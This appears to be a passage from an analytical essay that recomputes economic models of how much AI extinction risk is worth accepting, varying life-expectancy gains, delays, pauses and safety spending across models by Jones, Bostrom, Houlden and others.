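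### Recomputing Jones's cutoff

These calculations keep Jones's gamma of 2, discount rate of 1%, and growth rates of 10% with AI and 2% without it. Welfare is then 325 without AI and 341.7 with faster growth but no change in mortality, which gives the 4.9% cutoff.

In the model, a 9% rise in life expectancy takes people from 100 years to 109. The matching death rate is 1/109, or 0.917% a year, and adding the 1% discount rate makes 1.917%:

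AI with a small gain: 7/0.01917 − 1/0.11917 = 365.1 − 8.4 = 356.7

Cutoff: 1 − 325/356.7 = 8.9%

A late gain takes two steps. Suppose growth speeds up immediately but the death rate stays at 1% for 30 years and then halves. After 30 years of deaths and discounting at a combined 2%, later welfare has a weight of e^(−0.6), or 0.549. The two periods contribute:

First 30 years: 7 × (1 − 0.549)/0.02 − (1 − 0.027)/0.12 = 149.8

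All later years: 0.549 × (7/0.015 − 0.05/0.115) = 255.9

The total is 405.7, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/405.7, or 19.9%. The same method gives the other entries below:

| Life expectancy in the model with AI | Comparable change in a real population | Gain at once | Gain 10 years late | Gain 30 years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | None | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 109 years | Every death rate halves | 8.9% | 8.2% | 7.1% |
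| 125 years | About 20 extra years of life | 14.6% | 13.0% | 10.5% |
| 200 years | Lifespan doubles | 29.0% | 25.6% | 19.9% |
| 1,400 years | Everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old | 49.6% | 44.9% | 36.0% |

The size of the gain matters more than its timing, at least for delays of a few decades. Shrinking the gain from 100 years to 9 lowers the cutoff by 20 percentage points, while delaying the full gain by 30 years lowers it by 9 points. Because Jones's planner discounts later years, Bostrom's 1,400 years gives a cutoff of only about 50% here, and immortality would raise it only to 53%.

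At a gamma of 3, the cutoff is 6% if the small gain comes immediately and 4% if it comes 30 years later. Delayed growth would also lower the cutoffs. At a gamma of 2, the cutoff would be 3.9% if faster growth and the small gain both took 30 years to arrive.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarizes Jones's result as showing that explosive growth is worth the extinction risk only if utility is nearly logarithmic or people expect large gains in life expectancy. The gains must be large because a small gain in the model would justify using AI at a risk of 5% but not at 10%, the two median estimates in the survey of AI researchers.

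### How good is the approximation?

Turning a gain under the Gompertz law into an equivalent constant death rate is an approximation. It preserves the percentage rise in life expectancy at birth, but it ignores people's ages and alters when the extra years arrive.

A direct calculation for a 40-year-old suggests that the simplified method gives too low a cutoff for people already alive. The calculation uses death rates that follow the Gompertz law and leave this person about 41 years of life, as they do for Americans now, along with Jones's other inputs. Growth alone justifies a risk of about 6%. The cutoff rises to 18% if every death rate halves immediately, and to 14% if the halving comes 30 years later.

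The difference arises mainly because seven more years add 17% to a 40-year-old's remaining 41 years, rather than 9%. A newborn would have a lower cutoff than a 40-year-old, since most of the extra years would be about 80 years away. The cutoff for a real population therefore depends on whose lives the planner counts, but 18% is still well below 29%.

### Recomputing Bostrom's cutoff

Bostrom's simplest formula is easier to adjust. If people have 40 years left without AI and L years with it, the cutoff is 1 − 40/L. Seven extra years, the gain for a 40-year-old when death rates halve, give

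1 − 40/47 = 14.9%

The size of the gain also changes how long people should wait for a safer launch. The last two columns below use Bostrom's timing formula, with his 2.5% death rate before launch, safety research that cuts the risk by 10% a year, and no discounting:

| Extra years with AI | Cutoff for launching now or never | Launching now is best if the risk is below | Best wait if the risk is now 20% |
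|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15% | 2.9% | 18 years |
| 20 | 33% | 6.4% | 11 years |
| 40 | 50% | 9.6% | 7 years |
| 1,360 | 97% | 18.6% | 8 months |

Someone who dies during the wait loses whatever AI would have added to their life. That loss is much smaller if AI would have added seven years rather than 1,360, so with the smaller gain a long wait for a safer launch is worthwhile. Bostrom's case for short waits therefore depends on very large gains in lifespan, or on some other large benefit such as a much better quality of life.

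Slower aging falls between these cases. If people aged at half speed from 40 onward, they would gain about 27 years, which gives a cutoff of 40%. The gain is smaller than it would be if their lifespan doubled, because they have already aged for 40 years at the normal speed.

Delaying the gains hardly lowers the 97% cutoff unless people discount the future. If rejuvenation arrived 30 years after launch, with death rates unchanged until then, the cutoff would be 94%. At a 3% discount rate, the cutoff is 44% with no delay, 31% with a 10-year delay and 13% with a 30-year delay. For a seven-year gain, timing matters even without discounting. If death rates halved only from age 70, a 40-year-old would gain about four and a half years instead, and the cutoff would be around 10%.

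### Pauses when AI brings only growth

Houlden's 2024 extension of Jones's simpler model examines pausing AI on the assumption that AI doesn't lower death rates. In the model, society can run an AI that raises growth to 30% a year and carries a 1% annual chance of extinction. A six-month pause for safety research lowers that annual chance to 0.95% or 0.9%.

The pause helped only when extra consumption kept much of its value as people got richer and either the planner discounted the future lightly or the risk fell by the full 10%. At best, it raised the value of the future by 3.27%. In the other cases, the lost growth outweighed the safety gain, and the pause lowered that value by around 0.4%.

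Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the risk falling by roughly 10% for each year of waiting. The best pause was five years in one case, which lowered the annual risk from 1% to 0.6%, and 13 years in another, which lowered it to 0.27%. In most of the other cases, the best choice was not to pause.

In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code used to calculate these pause lengths. The program had sometimes stopped at a choice that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pauses are worthwhile in more cases, so the original results are not good evidence that long pauses are rarely worthwhile.

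If Houlden's model included lower death rates from advanced AI, a pause would do more harm in the model, since some people would die before the new medicine arrived. Extinction would also do more harm, because the people killed would otherwise have lived longer. Bostrom's formula suggests that the added harm from a pause is modest when the gain is only a few years of life.

### More births as well as fewer deaths

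harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, objects that Jones lets AI change the death rate but not the birth rate. An AI that could double lifespans could presumably affect births too, so the post replaces both with a single rate of population growth. It then compares four ways of valuing a larger population, assuming that AI raises consumption without limit and population growth from 1% to 2% a year:

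| How the model values population | Acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|
| Jones's original model, with the death rate halved | 30% |
| In proportion to the number of people | 52% |
| By the logarithm of the number of people | 36% |
| With value that levels off more sharply | 8% |

In the second version, the acceptable risk rises linearly with population growth, so fast enough growth would justify a risk above 100%, which is meaningless. harsimony introduces the last two versions to make the planner more cautious about risking the whole population.

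The 8% is close to the 7.1% cutoff in Jones's model with infinite consumption and no mortality gain, because today's population is already so large that further growth adds almost nothing in the last version. harsimony finds a median of 25% among published estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, and infers that most of these models would favor going ahead. That inference depends on a large demographic benefit. With no mortality gain, or one that raised life expectancy by 9%, Jones's cutoff would be far below 25%.

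### A model that leaves out mortality

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much lower cutoff than Jones. Their planner compares ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with growth of 5% to 40% after AI takes over economic decisions, and AI has no effect on ordinary death rates. In their main case, with 30% growth, a gamma of 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (One passage misprints this as 0.0028%.)

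The missing mortality gain explains only part of the difference from Jones, whose cutoff is 4.9% even for growth alone. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum people need to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level, a year of life is already worth more than 99% of its maximum, compared with 86% in Jones's model at a gamma of 2, so extra wealth can add little to its value.

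Growiec and Prettner discuss the possibility that AI also reduces other dangers, which they treat as a lower background risk of human extinction. They compare this to Jones's mortality gain and agree that it would always favor the gamble. But they point out that AI could also raise the background risk, for example by designing deadly pathogens, and that the risk from AI seems several orders of magnitude larger than any risk AI could remove.

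That argument is reasonable for asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war, but not for heart disease. About 1% of people die from ordinary causes each year, a rate far higher than the background risk of extinction. Adding a 1% death rate to the model's 3% discount rate and then halving the death rate would raise the cutoff from 0.28% to about 13%. Raising life expectancy by 9% instead would give a cutoff of about 2.3%, which is low but still eight times the original. Because wealth adds so little to the value of life here, even a small mortality gain largely determines the cutoff.

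In *The Paradox of Doom*, the same two economists give a reason not to simply add the two risks together. People who care about their descendants can partly offset their own deaths by having children, but they can't offset human extinction. If births replace deaths and people value their family line as much as themselves, only the extinction risk makes them discount the future. On that view, longer individual lives would justify much less risk.

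### How much to spend on safety

Longer lives have a different effect in Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending, which assumes that society will develop AI anyway and estimates how much it should pay to reduce the risk. The main version includes no reduction in death rates from AI and values an average American's remaining life at about 180 times annual consumption per person.

As a rough guide, the amount to spend on safety, relative to consumption, is

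(% fall in risk from 1% more spending) × (extinction risk) × (value of remaining life)

With cautious inputs, this is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. Raising the value of remaining life by 9% would increase the result to about 2%, and doubling that value would bring it to 3.6%. Longer lives are a reason to accept more risk in Jones's earlier model, because people get them only by using the AI, but a reason to spend more on safety in the spending model, because extinction would take them away.

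Jones's full calculation gives optimal safety spending of 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade, or 8.3% if a life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values of life from $5 million to $15 million, and gives longer lives as one possible reason for the upper end. Spending at least 1% of GDP was best in 65% of the simulations. The case for substantial safety spending therefore doesn't require AI to extend life.

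### Models from 2026

Bostrom's 2026 model includes a very large mortality gain, but other models from that year weigh the risk against different benefits. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and building stronger models. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed. Doing safety research first and delaying development by up to a year could cut this to 8%, but customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

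Gan doesn't count longer lives as a benefit, and reports the risk and the value of services separately, so the model has no risk cutoff. Including lower death rates would strengthen the case against delay, but probably not by enough to change the choice. If AI immediately halved American death rates, a little under 0.5% of the population would die because of a year's delay, while delay would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%.

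*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that choose between speed and safety. It finds that once the market is large enough, companies race even though they expect building the technology to leave them worse off. Large medical benefits could make such a race more likely if they raised companies' potential earnings, even where the benefits would not justify the risk to society.

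### Life extension without dangerous AI

A cutoff compares two futures, so only the gain that depends on the risky step counts in its favor. Suppose safer tools, such as specialized AI for designing drugs, could halve the death rate immediately. In Jones's model, welfare without the dangerous AI would then be

7/0.015 − 1/0.035 = 466.7 − 28.6 = 438.1

Welfare with AI would still be 458.0, so the cutoff would fall from 29% to 1 − 438.1/458.0, or 4.3%. This is slightly below the 4.9% for growth alone, because extinction would now destroy longer lives.

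If safer methods could achieve the same gains later, the dangerous AI's only advantage would be achieving them sooner. The cutoff would be about 9% if safer methods halved the death rate 10 years later than the AI, and about 15% if they did so 30 years later. Houlden found a similar effect for economic growth. In the case that changed most, allowing 2% yearly growth without AI cut the best length of time to run the risky AI from 37 years to 15.

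Bostrom's formula gives his 97% cutoff when there is no chance that medicine would bring people 1,400 years of life without superintelligence. A 10% chance would lower the cutoff to 87%, and a 50% chance to 49%, ignoring any difference in when the medicine arrived. If people were certain to get the same medicine in time anyway, the cutoff would be zero, however long it let them live.
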